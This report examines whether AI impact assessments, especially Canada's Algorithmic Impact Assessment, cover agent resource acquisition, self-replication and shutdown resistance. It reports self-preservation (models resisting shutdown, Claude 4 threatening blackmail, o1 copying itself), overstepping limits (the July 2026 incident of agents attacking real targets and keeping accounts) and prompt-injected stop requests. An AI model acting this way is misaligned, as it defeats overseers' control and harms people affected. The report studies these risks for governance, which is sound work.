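# Do AI impact assessments ask about resource acquisition, self-replication and resistance to shutdown?

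## Impact assessments and the three agent hazards

An AI impact assessment is a structured set of questions about whom an AI system may affect, how badly, and what the responsible organisation will do about it. Staff answer the questions before the system goes into use and, where the scheme requires it, again while the system runs. The idea comes from the environmental impact assessments that developers write for roads and dams, and the privacy impact assessments that public bodies write before collecting personal records. A risk-management framework is broader. It guides an organisation in finding, measuring and treating risks over the whole life of a system, and it may contain no questionnaire.

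Staff of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, usually fill in the assessment. The provider, which develops the system or its underlying model, may only supply documentation. Some schemes convert the answers into a score that determines which controls the deployer must adopt and how senior an official must sign, while under others the document is just filed. If the answers rest on no evidence and affect no decision, the assessment is a checkbox exercise, which staff complete only because a rule requires it.

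The early instruments date from a time when AI in government mostly meant software that scores people or makes decisions about them, such as who gets an interview or whose benefit claim needs a second look. Such software can treat one group worse than another, leak personal data, or produce a refusal that nobody can explain or appeal. Their questions therefore concern bias, privacy, due process (a fair procedure) and recourse (a way to challenge the result), all of which remain relevant to newer systems. Academic research on automated decision-making had much the same focus. According to *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), that research had paid little attention to more agentic systems because organisations had not yet deployed them widely to the public.

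An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human supervision. Suppose a government department uses an ordinary one to triage small-business grant applications. The agent reads each application, checks the firm against public registers, and places the file in a queue for the officers who make the award. It has a budget for record searches, a cloud account to run its jobs, and stored credentials for the department's databases. It can also start sub-agents, which are further agents that each take on a piece of the work.

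An assessor used to reviewing software that scores applicants will rightly examine the queue closely, because a biased queue harms applicants. The agent's budget, account, credentials and sub-agents make other problems possible, namely resource acquisition, self-replication and resistance to shutdown.

### The hazards, with the grants agent as the example

| Term | Meaning | An innocent instance | A serious instance |
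|---|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | An agent obtains money, computing power, credentials, accounts or access beyond what its task authorised it to use | Large files stall the queue, and the agent rents a bigger machine than its limit allows | The agent uses a stored credential to open outside accounts and keeps them after the grant round closes |
| Self-replication | An agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine or account | During maintenance the agent installs itself on a spare departmental server to keep the queue moving | The agent installs itself on an outside server that nobody in the department knows about |
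| Self-proliferation | Unauthorised spread in general, which includes self-replication and the unauthorised starting of further agents | The agent starts forty sub-agents to clear a backlog when its limit is ten | Sub-agents start sub-agents of their own, and nobody holds a complete list |
| Shutdown resistance | Behaviour that prevents, delays or undoes an attempt to stop or deactivate the system, whatever its cause | An officer orders a halt, and the agent finishes the file in hand first | The agent disables the stop mechanism, or a sub-agent starts it up again after the halt |

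Whether an agent's behaviour counts as resource acquisition or self-proliferation depends on what someone authorised it to do. An agent that spends its budget on record searches has not acquired anything improperly. But if the department never recorded the agent's limits, nobody can tell afterwards whether it exceeded them, so an assessor asking about these hazards must first ask for the limits.

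The phrase "a copy of itself" also needs care. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as an agent reproducing its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), application code and running environment on other machines without human supervision. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a complete, functional replica. But a department that uses a commercial model through the provider's interface does not hold the weights, so its agent could copy only the surrounding software: instructions, code, memory and credentials. The copy would still be a second working agent, possibly on a machine that the department does not control. It would be much easier to stop than a copy with its own weights, because it would depend on the same provider, which could cut off its access.

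Finally, "shutdown resistance" describes behaviour, whatever its cause. An officer trying to stop an agent has the same problem whether the agent deliberately evades the halt or a badly configured automatic restart undoes it.

### Why a grants agent would do any of this

Chan and colleagues look for the explanation in properties of the deployed system. They decline to treat agency as something that a system either has or lacks. Instead they name four characteristics that tend to raise it, particularly in combination:

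- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

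Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types each query, picks the papers and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, including choosing the papers. They contrast this with a factory robot, which is autonomous because it may run for days without an operator, but has little agency in their sense because it can affect only the product in front of it.

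When told to "clear the queue by Friday", the grants agent ranks high on all four properties. The instruction leaves the method open, the agent's purchases and database queries take effect at once, its goal is to reduce the number of files left, and its choice on Tuesday about how many sub-agents to start affects what it can do on Thursday. An advantage of using these properties is that a deployer can check all of them and change most of them, for example by requiring a person to approve new accounts. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, uses the same four properties to characterise agents. In the index, only 19.4% of systems disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations, so deployers may struggle to answer an assessment from the supplier's paperwork.

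Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what such systems do. They insist that people, not the software, remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring.

The other account, instrumental convergence, concerns goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that some intermediate aims help with almost any final aim. Money is the standard example. Continued operation is another, since an agent that has been switched off can't finish its task. The argument doesn't assume malice or a fear of death. More computing power would clear the grants queue faster, and a shutdown partway through would leave it uncleared. If the argument holds, an assessor cannot dismiss these hazards on the grounds that the agent's purpose is harmless, because the argument applies to almost any purpose.

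In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) lays out the argument that AI agents are likely to avoid shutdown in three steps: for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent improves its chances of success by preserving itself; agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation; and so they are likely to avoid shutdown. He finds a gap between the first step and the second. An agent may have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying switched on. Even if self-preservation serves one goal, it may not serve the whole set. To tell whether it does, we would also need to know what the other goals are and how the agent weighs them.

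Elliott Thornley (2024), as Thorstad presents him, gives a formal version of the argument. An agent faces a shutdown button that will be pressed with probability *g*. It can leave the button alone, lower the probability to some *f* < *g*, or raise it to some *h* > *g*. Thornley makes six assumptions. Five are fairly standard principles of rational choice, such as that preferences are transitive. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the resulting prospects, not about whether it has tampered with the button. He then proves that an agent which prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing. (An agent with the opposite preference will press it.) Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something he has found on a walk but drops it when told, because a preference can be conditional on a request. Testers have to find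 out whether a given agent's preferences work the same way.

Thorstad questions the claim that future systems would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, and he thinks its advocates need to supply substantially more support for it. He does not expect critics to contest the weaker claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. That weaker claim is enough for a department deciding whether to ask about shutdown resistance in its grants agent, because a modest chance that the agent ignores a halt while holding live credentials seems a good enough reason to ask.

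### Resource acquisition and the July 2026 incident

Evaluators tend to measure resource acquisition as part of tests for something else, such as self-replication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did well on tasks that involved obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other tasks that replication requires. The testers assigned these tasks, so the results show ability but include no case of a model acquiring resources without authorization, which is the hazard.

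Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber-security challenges 122 times to test how well agents could solve them. It found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was running with its filters against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two. According to Scientific American, the actions included contacting people with malicious files, planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and leaving behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a restricted environment. A technical paper quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with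 no known real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

Most of the 19 actions look like attempts at unauthorised access or influence. The leftover accounts are resource acquisition in the strict sense, because they go beyond what the task allowed and outlast it. They are not self-replication, because an account that another agent could pick up later is not a copy of the agent. Gaining access to somebody's system would not be self-replication either. Misconduct before anyone tries to stop an agent is not evidence about how it responds to a stop. The frequency, about one run in twelve, comes from an exercise in which hacking was the assigned task, so it cannot be applied to an agent that sorts grant applications. The way the problem arose is still relevant to such an agent. AISI granted a broad permission for a legitimate reason, and some agents used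 it on targets that nobody had approved.

### Self-replication: ability, and copying without being asked

Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The tests use simplified versions of the task, and the testers told the models to attempt it. At the time, AISI had no evidence of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously.

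*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between a human deliberately launching a self-replicating agent and an agent replicating on its own initiative. The distinction matters for an assessment because different people have to guard against each case. A deliberate launch is a security threat to every organisation, whether or not it runs any AI. A deployer would have to ask whether its own system might replicate on its own initiative. The paper reports that agents have attempted to copy themselves or their weights in controlled tests, though typically in response to specific triggers in the situation. In a 2024 test by Apollo Research, for example, OpenAI's o1 model had a strong goal and found internal messages suggesting that it would be replaced. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the model tried to copy itself and interfere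 with its successor in about 2% of tests.

Zhang and colleagues make a much stronger claim. They tested 21 models without instructing them to replicate, and report that over half showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure. In one of their two settings, an agent ran an online service on a cluster of machines and had to keep response times down as demand rose. Adding copies of the service was a sensible way to do this, so the researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than the task needed, over ten trials for each model. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct made too many in every trial, for a total of 66 copies. Claude Sonnet 4 also replicated in every trial but never made more copies than needed, for a total of 20.

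The design usefully separates the ability to copy from copying too much. But the agent already had permission to manage the cluster, so an extra copy there is waste or, at worst, the unauthorised starting of further agents. That falls well short of the definition in the same paper, which involves an agent copying its weights to other machines and running without supervision. The finding supports a worry about self-proliferation in the sense of an agent starting forty sub-agents, but gives little support to a worry about agents escaping to outside servers.

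One variant of the experiment is more informative for a deployer. The researchers forbade the agents to consume cluster resources but left the original objective in place, so the instructions conflicted. The replication rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90% of trials to 20%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial. Its overuse score stayed at zero because that score compares the number of copies with the number the task needed and does not factor in the prohibition. Under the definition of resource acquisition above, which depends on whether the agent had authority, this replication is about the clearest breach in the data. An assessor who accepted the summary score as evidence would have missed it, although with ten trials per model, no single percentage is precise.

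### Shutdown resistance, and the argument over what it is

Of the three hazards, shutdown resistance has been tested and debated the most. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. In another much-discussed test, a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to switch it off at 5pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

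In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team reran the Palisade set-up, read through Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. The resistance vanished once the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that it also vanished when the team told three leading models how to shut themselves down, and when it told them that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That last result would be surprising if the models had a drive to survive.

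This dispute about causes matters a lot for forecasting. An agent that ignores a halt because it is finishing its task will probably respond to better instructions. An agent that tried to keep running regardless of its task would be a different and much worse problem, but these experiments give little reason to think it exists. The DeepMind result is only partly comforting for deployers, because they write the instructions. If ambiguity about priorities produces shutdown resistance, a department that tells its agent to clear the queue by Friday, without mentioning halts, has created the conditions for it.

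In the most recent of these tests, *ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and noted how seven current models replied. They ran 63,000 trials over two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real developers' sessions. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. Overall non-compliance was low, at 0.8% and 3.6% on the two benchmarks and 1.4% on the developers' sessions, but rates varied widely by model and task set. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of trials on one benchmark and 11.7% on the other, while four of the seven models complied every time in the developers' sessions.

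In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that the request was genuine. In some replies the model put the task first, and in others it gave the reason that the work was nearly done. One model, warned about its token budget (its allowance of text to process) and ordered to terminate, wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that such stated reasons do not establish an underlying motive. The figures should also be read cautiously because the set-up listed postponing and refusing among the available responses, so a model that postponed was choosing an option it had been given. In addition, 18.5% of the non-compliant replies in the developers' sessions agreed to stop but used the label for postponement.

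Agents failed to stop more often without the signature check. On one benchmark, the failure rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In 77% of the failures across all runs without the check, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for time, so monitoring that looks for refusals would miss them. Agents also stopped when they should have continued. When the researchers hid a stop request in data the agent was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. The grants agent reads documents written by strangers, so if a department trains it to obey any stop request without a way to check the source, an applicant could switch it off with a line in an attachment.

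All of this concerns how a model responds to a request to stop. In the benchmark tests, the researchers did not execute the models' proposed commands, and nobody tried to cut off a running process from outside. An agent that keeps working after an order to stop has delayed its shutdown, which is enough to meet the definition. The researchers did not test whether an agent could keep running after an operator withdraws its credentials and closes its cloud account.

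### How good the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered the full scope of that property, and had findings that would hold in real deployment. No study scored high on the last criterion. The team rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". The two studies on replication pointed in opposite directions. Resource acquisition is not among the eight properties they assessed.

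These grades describe the strength and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability. The systems they cover date from mid-2025 at the latest, so neither the *ShutdownMod* results nor the July incident bears on them. Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may be unable to gather realistic evidence on the most dangerous behaviours, since that would mean letting an agent try to spread in the world. Their selection of studies introduces a bias in the opposite direction, because they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, but the evidence still came out weak.

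The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, is consistent with this. It reported that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the behaviour in laboratories, where models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that current systems did not show them consistently in deployment. Calling a risk "speculative" matters because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) left speculative risks out of its guidance on generative AI. The word is a fair description of an agent copying itself to outside servers unprompted, but not of an agent continuing to work after a halt, which researchers have now measured many times. Since July 2026 it has also been a poor description of agents leaving unauthorised accounts behind them.

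### The coverage test

One can check whether an assessment would catch each hazard by asking the same two questions of every instrument. The first is how directly the instrument covers the hazard. Coverage is *explicit* if the instrument names the hazard, in whatever words, *indirect* if it only contains a question that could reveal the hazard, and *absent* if it does neither. The second is whether the answer changes a score, a required control or the decision to deploy. If a framework has no questionnaire, its recommended actions take the place of the questions.

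"Indirect" is the easiest rating to give too generously, since a determined reader can find a hint of almost anything in a question about "other risks". For the grants agent, the department can truthfully answer yes to "Can a person override the system's decision?", because an officer may move any application up or down the queue. That answer doesn't show whether the agent stops when told to, so coverage of shutdown resistance is absent. The question "How would you withdraw the system from service, and when did you last try it?" gives useful indirect coverage, because a truthful answer has to deal with the sub-agents and the live credentials, and a department that has never tried will have to admit it. A question asking whether anyone has tested the agent's response to a stop order in the middle of a task would be explicit.

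Whether an instrument names a hazard does not determine whether it limits that hazard. An instrument might define self-replication carefully in its glossary but attach no question, score or control to it, and the grants agent would then go live exactly as it would have without the definition. Another might never mention self-replication but require a named official to approve every new account and every increase in the number of sub-agents, which would help the department more.

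## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire

Federal departments in Canada must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they start using an automated decision system. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government administration, requires this in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a background page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which administers the rules.

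The questionnaire has nearly doubled in length. An early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page listed 65 risk questions, about features of the project that could cause harm, and 41 mitigation questions, about how the department is managing that harm. Two years earlier, the same page listed 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. A June 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

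The answers add up to a score, which places the project at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The levels describe how much the automated decision could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, or the environment, and how long the effects would last. This scale works well for a decision such as refusing a grant, but poorly for an agent's unauthorised spending, because that spending is not an effect of any decision about an applicant.

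A higher level brings stricter controls. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, read with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the main ones were these:

| Control | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
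| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plans for when the system is unavailable | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

The government amended the Directive in June 2025, but the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

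Most of these controls concern the decision about the applicant. Level III requires a person to make the final decision, but officers in the example department already make the awards, so this control would not change the agent's budget or sub-agents. Approval by the deputy head would probably help more, since the deputy head can ask about anything before signing. The Directive also requires a security risk assessment and appropriate safeguards at every level, and a good security team might well examine the agent's stored credentials. But according to the peer review guide, those safeguards are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. That purpose fits break-ins by outsiders better than an agent's misuse of access the department gave it.

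### Which text departments now answer

The questions below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which gives the full questionnaire as it stood that spring, before the June update. The tool's May 2026 page describes the same thirteen sections in the same order.

The placement of two questions also suggests that the published form follows the spring text. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), a draft from the previous autumn, puts the question about who developed the system in the section on the algorithm and the question about who is accountable for it in the section on data quality. The spring text and the 2026 page both put these questions in the section on the system. The wording of some questions may still have changed, so a department should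 check the live form before relying on a particular number.

### Questions about what the system can reach

Question 5.9 requires the department to state whether it has a process to grant, monitor and revoke access permission *to the system*. For the grants agent, this means deciding which officers can log in and see the queue. The question doesn't cover the agent's own access to anything else, so the department can truthfully answer yes while the agent holds credentials for databases it no longer needs.

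Question 9.9 is the closest to covering the agent's own connections: "Will the system interface with other IT systems?" The department can answer only yes or no, and would answer yes both for a program that looks things up in one public register and for an agent that can change records in the payments database. It doesn't have to list the other systems, describe what the agent may do in them or name whoever issued the agent's credentials.

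Question 13.4 concerns whether the system uses information in a closed environment, with no connection to the internet, an internal network or any other system. A yes would be more useful than a no, because an agent that really worked under those conditions couldn't rent a server, open an outside account or install itself on another machine. But the grants agent checks public registers, so its department has to answer no, and the answer will be the same for most useful agents. The question belongs to the privacy section, and there is no follow-up about which connections the department allows or what it does to limit them.

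The remaining question, 2.5, requires the department to describe how it will keep the system to the client needs it has identified. This is the most promising of the group, because the department must answer in its own words. A conscientious team could describe the agent's spending limit, permissions and maximum number of sub-agents. But the question is about purpose, and an agent can acquire resources without departing from its purpose. The grants agent that rents a bigger machine than its limit allows is still trying to clear the queue for applicants. If the argument from instrumental convergence is right, agents that acquire resources will usually be doing so to serve their purpose.

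The question invites evidence of confinement but doesn't require it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that prioritises recalculation work in Employment Insurance, the federal scheme for people who lose their jobs, include a reply to an earlier version of the question. The reply opens with the statement that "strict adherence" to the Treasury Board Secretariat's guidelines is crucial, which could introduce an answer about almost any system. This model may have needed no further limits, and one reply about a model that sorts work items can't show how departments would describe an agent.

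### Questions about change and spread

Question 6.6 is "Will the algorithm continue to learn and evolve as it is used?" A department that answers yes must also state whether it has mechanisms to monitor the changes, a follow-up that the autumn draft lacked. This is a sensible check on a model that retrains itself on new cases and drifts away from the version staff tested.

A system can replicate itself without learning. If the grants agent installs itself on a spare server, the copy has the same model and instructions as the original, so the truthful answer to question 6.6 is still no. The answer is also no if the agent starts dozens of sub-agents while its model stays the same.

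Question 12.19 also covers monitoring, specifically whether the department has processes to detect changes in the system's performance over time. What those processes would detect depends largely on what the department counts as performance. If it measures only the speed and accuracy of triage, forty unauthorised sub-agents might look like an improvement, because the queue would move faster. A department that also counted running agents, open accounts and daily spending would notice the problem at once. It could report those measures under 12.19, but it could also truthfully answer yes without monitoring any of them.

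The questions on record-keeping have a similar gap. Under 12.2 and 12.7 the department states whether its audit trail captures every recommendation or decision and identifies the version of the system behind each one. These records may not reveal sub-agents that nobody had listed. A sub-agent that only starts other sub-agents makes no recommendation about a grant, and those that do make recommendations may all run the same version. The department could therefore truthfully answer yes to both questions without knowing how many agents were running.

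### Questions about stopping the system

Question 5.8 is the closest the form comes to addressing shutdown. It asks whether the department has a non-automated alternative if the system is unavailable for an extended period. A yes has some value because officers who can go back to sorting applications by hand will hesitate less before halting a misbehaving agent. A department without a fallback may delay halting it because the grant round has a deadline.

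But 5.8 is about a system that stops when the department wants it to run. Shutdown resistance is the opposite failure, and a manual procedure doesn't help establish whether an agent, when told to stop, will finish its current file, ignore the order or leave sub-agents running. The plans the Directive requires at Levels III and IV have the same limit, since they also deal with the system being unavailable.

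Question 12.3.1 concerns a log of when staff performed overrides. In context, this means overriding the system's output at a decision point, so the answer doesn't show whether the agent stops when ordered to.

Applied strictly, the coverage test gives this result:

| Hazard | Coverage | Nearest questions | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Indirect, and weak | 2.5 | A written description, with no answer options that could carry points |
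| Self-replication, and self-proliferation more widely | Absent | 6.6, 9.9, 12.19, 13.4 | Any points reflect learning, connections or monitoring of performance, whether or not the system can copy itself or start others |
| Shutdown resistance | Absent | 5.8, 12.3.1 | Any points reflect a manual fallback or a log of overrides |

A no to 13.4 is weak grounds for a more generous rating of self-replication. It shows that copying to another machine is possible, but nearly every connected system shares that answer, so it doesn't help identify the systems that need attention. The form also gives the department no reason to think about copying when it answers.

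### How the answers become a level

Each risk question can add points to a raw impact score with a maximum of 169. Questions about data can add up to 55 points and those about impact on people and the environment up to 52, together 63% of the maximum. The project's background can add up to 22 points, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat weights each question by judging its significance relative to the others, and the use of personal data is one example of something that raises the score.

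In May 2024, the section on the system consisted of a single question with a maximum score of zero, so a department's account of what its system could do had no influence on the impact level. The section now has nine questions with a combined maximum score of 17. This is a real improvement, but none of the questions ask about spending, credentials or further agents.

Mitigation questions count toward a separate score with a maximum of 77. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, the form deducts 15% from the raw impact score to get the "current score". Otherwise, the current score equals the raw score.

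Suppose that the grants agent has a raw score of 90. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Without the deduction, 90 out of 169 is 53%, which falls in Level III (51% to 75%).
2. The threshold for the deduction is 80% of 77, or 61.6, so the department needs 62 mitigation points.
3. With the deduction, the score is 90 × 0.85 = 76.5.
4. 76.5 out of 169 is 45%, which falls in Level II (26% to 50%).

The last step assumes that the level depends on the current score. The tool's page refers only to the project's "score percentage", without specifying which score. The current score is much more likely, because otherwise the deduction would have no purpose. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an online version of the form that predates the June 2025 update, also displays the current score beneath the impact level. If the level depended on the raw score instead, the agent would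 stay at Level III.

According to a warning on the page, carrying out the controls that the Directive requires does not change the level. The warning is consistent with this reading because those controls follow from a level the form has already assigned, whereas the mitigation score comes from answers given in the form before then.

Under the 2023 text, moving down from Level III to Level II would mean the department no longer needed the deputy head's approval, continuity plans or completed training courses, and the rules would no longer require a person to make the final decision. The deduction has a greater effect at the top of the scale. Level IV begins at a raw score of 129 points, but with the deduction any project up to 149 points drops to Level III. Projects in about half of the Level IV range can therefore avoid needing Treasury Board approval.

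Consultations are worth up to 10 mitigation points, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are worth the other 67. The threshold is 62, so a department can earn the whole deduction without consulting anyone. It also doesn't need a spending limit for its agent, a cap on sub-agents or a tested way to stop them, and no question gives points specifically for having these.

The 15% deduction applies to the whole raw score, so thorough bias testing also takes points off for risks that bias testing can't reduce. A general discount is still reasonable in some ways, because a department that meets the 80% threshold has probably managed its project with some care, and 15% is a modest reward. It may be tolerable for software that only scores applicants, where data, fairness and privacy cover much of what can go wrong, but it's harder to defend for an agent with a budget, which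 poses more risks outside those areas.

### What a budget, a cloud account and sub-agents change

The department might first complete the form for a basic version of its grants software, which only checks applications against public registers and sorts them. It might later give the software a budget, a cloud account, stored credentials and the ability to start sub-agents, then complete the form again.

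Nearly all the answers stay the same. The decision still concerns grants, and the system still supports an officer who makes the award. Wrongly refusing a small business would have effects as serious and as reversible as before. The personal information is also the same. The answer to question 9.9 is still yes because the software already exchanged data with other systems, and the answer to 13.4 is still no because it was never a closed system.

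Two scored answers might change. Question 3.5 is about whether the system could be at heightened risk of exploitation by malicious actors, for instance through fraud. An agent with money and credentials is a more attractive target than a program with neither, though a department that hands out grants may already have answered yes. In question 5.10, one of the few places where an agent's use of computing power could affect its score, the department rates the environmental effect of running the system. Dozens of sub-agents on rented machines use more electricity, which could in principle raise the rating.

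The team could also mention the new powers in its free-text answers, such as the project description or the "Other" box in the list of capabilities, where a capable reviewer would notice them. But the list already has an option for automating workflows, which fits both versions well enough that the team doesn't have to write anything more.

Changing the answers to questions 3.5 and 5.10 might add about four points to the raw score. The Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, the documentation for an open-source prototype of the form, explains that developers write the weight of each answer into its label, so an answer labelled "item1-3" adds three points. Its sample question only illustrates the format and does not show the weights of 3.5 or 5.10, so this is a rough estimate from the published totals. The ten questions about the project share 22 points and the nine about the system share 17,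 or around two points per question. Four more points would raise the raw score from 90 to 94, which is 56% before the deduction and 47% after it. The agent would therefore stay at Level III without the deduction, or Level II with it.

The true weights could differ from these averages. But with the deduction, the agent would stay at Level II up to a raw score of 99, so the two answers would have to add ten points in total to change its level. The weights don't matter for questions whose answers don't change.

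Even a higher level would not require the department to limit the sub-agents. The extra controls would bring in senior officials and require more training, and either might lead somebody to ask about the sub-agents.

### When the department doesn't know the answer

Under the form's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should "select the lowest score option for the question." This rule was already in place in May 2024.

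A department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether its audit trail records every recommendation gets no credit. It has the opposite effect for risk questions, where the lowest score means the lowest risk. If a supplier won't disclose whether its product keeps learning from the cases it handles, then under the rule the department should answer question 6.6 as if it had established that the product doesn't learn.

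*The AI Agent Index* found that suppliers often disclose little about their agents. A department that bought a poorly documented agent would have to leave many of its risks unknown, and the questionnaire would count each of them as small.

Unknown answers can also remove the requirement for expert review, which might have caught them. Expert review starts at Level II. A project with 45 raw points scores 27%, just inside that level. If unknown answers lower its score by three raw points, it falls to 25%, which is Level I, and no outside expert has to look at the form.

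The rule has some merit at the design stage, when many facts are still open and a department needs a provisional result. The department must complete the form again before launch, when it should know more. But the rule also applies after the design stage, and the form already contains a better method. When asked whether the training data represent the clients and whether those data contain biases, a department can answer "Unsure" and must then explain why. Questions 6.6 and 9.9 don't offer that option.

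### Publication, review and penalties

Despite these gaps, the arrangements around the questionnaire are strong. Departments could much more easily treat an assessment as a formality if nobody published or checked it. They must publish their final results in both official languages. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes an assessment of facial recognition in the passport programme and one of a model that helps to decide whether foreign students may extend their study permits. People outside government can therefore read a department's answer to a question like 2.5 and judge whether it has substance.

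From Level II upwards, outside experts also check the assessment. In its guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs them to compare the answers with the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause their review until the department has dealt with them. The Secretariat also encourages reviewers to comment on technical and ethical matters outside the guide's list, so a reviewer who understood agents could raise the question of sub-agents without waiting for a new form. The guide adds that the assessment is not enough on its own and that the department also needs continuous risk management based on recognised frameworks.

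The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Directive gives the government the right to access and test suppliers' proprietary software when an audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary. This could be the most valuable clause when a supplier has published little about its agent. A department that doesn't comply faces whatever measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, and individuals can face consequences too.

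Departments must also review their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, and the tool's page suggests more frequent reviews where the operating environment changes quickly. It is less clear whether an agent's new powers would trigger a review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts upgrades to a system's analytical capabilities or functioning as significant changes, and the power to start sub-agents should qualify. Routine maintenance doesn't count, and departments could easily treat a larger budget or one more credential as routine. A change in where the department hosts the system, such as moving it unaltered to the cloud, doesn't count either, and an agent that installed itself on a spare departmental server would look similar on paper.

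These arrangements apply to every question on the form. If the Secretariat added one scored question about whether anyone had tested that the agent and its sub-agents stop when ordered to, the answer would be made public, outside experts would have to check it for systems rated Level II or higher, and a false answer could have consequences. Few other ways of introducing such a question would give it as much force so quickly.

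The government could have added questions about resource acquisition, self-replication and resistance to shutdown during its most recent review of the Directive, which was open for consultation until January 2025. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) summarises the submission from AIGS Canada, an advocacy group. The group called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, planning for different scenarios and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It compared these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. The June 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. But the spring text of the questionnaire doesn't ask for a safety case, and its wording of items 2.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 9.9 is almost the same as in the consultation draft.

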